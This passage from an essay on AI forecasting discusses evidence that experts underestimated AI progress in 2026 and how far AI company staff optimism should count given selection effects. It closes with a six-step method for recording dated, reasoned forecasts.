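Outside forecasters have also tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in an earlier tournament did so even more than specialists. Forecasters may have underestimated AI again in 2026. When the panel's spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert on the panel expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.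 On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

However, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Many of Anthropic's staff would probably be optimistic whether or not they had seen anything remarkable, just as glider builders were hopeful in the 1890s. Their careers, and often their money, also depend on the company's success. The 1,334 answers are not independent, because colleagues share the same conversations and evidence. Much of the staff's work is also programming, at which AI is unusually good. More than half of them think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think this about their own jobs. Both groups could be right, because they do different work.

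A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this kind of selection matters. Suppose 90% of the staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 if one were coming, and 70% would expect it even if one were not. Their optimism then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A member of the public who gave the discovery a 39% chance should therefore raise that to only about 45%.

An insider's change of mind is better evidence than their general optimism, since they may have been optimistic before they took the job. Chanute, for instance, began to reconsider adding a motor just after watching the Wrights' 1902 glider. If Anthropic asked the same employees the same question twice a year, outsiders could see whether their expectations rose after a new internal model. Answers from people who had moved between companies, or who had left and had nothing to gain, would also help.

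Insiders probably deserve more weight when they predict what systems they have already used will do in the next year or so. They have no clear advantage in predicting when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation, because that depends on many fields they do not work in. Superforecasters on the panel expected AI to master eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, so they can't simply be treated as the more cautious group.

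### Recording beliefs now

Future historians of AI will have far more explicit forecasts than historians of flight or fission have. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good example to follow because it collects experts' reasons as well as their forecasts. In its first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Anyone can record forecasts and the reasons for them on a smaller scale.

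1. Define the event and say who will judge it. A mathematician might choose the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. The event could be that independent mathematicians accept a complete proof, in either direction, by 31 December 2028.

2. Write down today's date and a probability, such as 35%. Add the year by which the chance reaches 50%, because people often give inconsistent answers to the two forms of the question.

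3. Give the reasons, and state what information and interests lie behind them. A reader in 2050 will want to know whether the mathematician had used an unreleased model or owned shares in the company that made it.

4. Name a result that would change the forecast, and check that the numbers fit together. If the result has a chance q of occurring, and the forecast would become p₁ with it and p₂ without it, then today's forecast should be

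   p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

Suppose the mathematician sees a 40% chance that AI will prove an important partial result by the end of 2027, which would raise the forecast from 35% to 60%. If no such proof appears, the forecast should fall to about 18%, since 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 18% is about 35%. Someone who would stay at 35% either way has not named a result that would change their mind.

5. Answer Yudkowsky's question to the panel as well, by naming the least impressive feat that AI will almost certainly not achieve within two years. This is a quick test of whether a belief that AGI is far away rules anything out.

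6. Store the entry where nobody can quietly change it, and add a new dated entry every six months instead of editing the old one. Employees who can't publish their forecasts can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal a detailed entry, but if they release the text years later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that not a word has changed.
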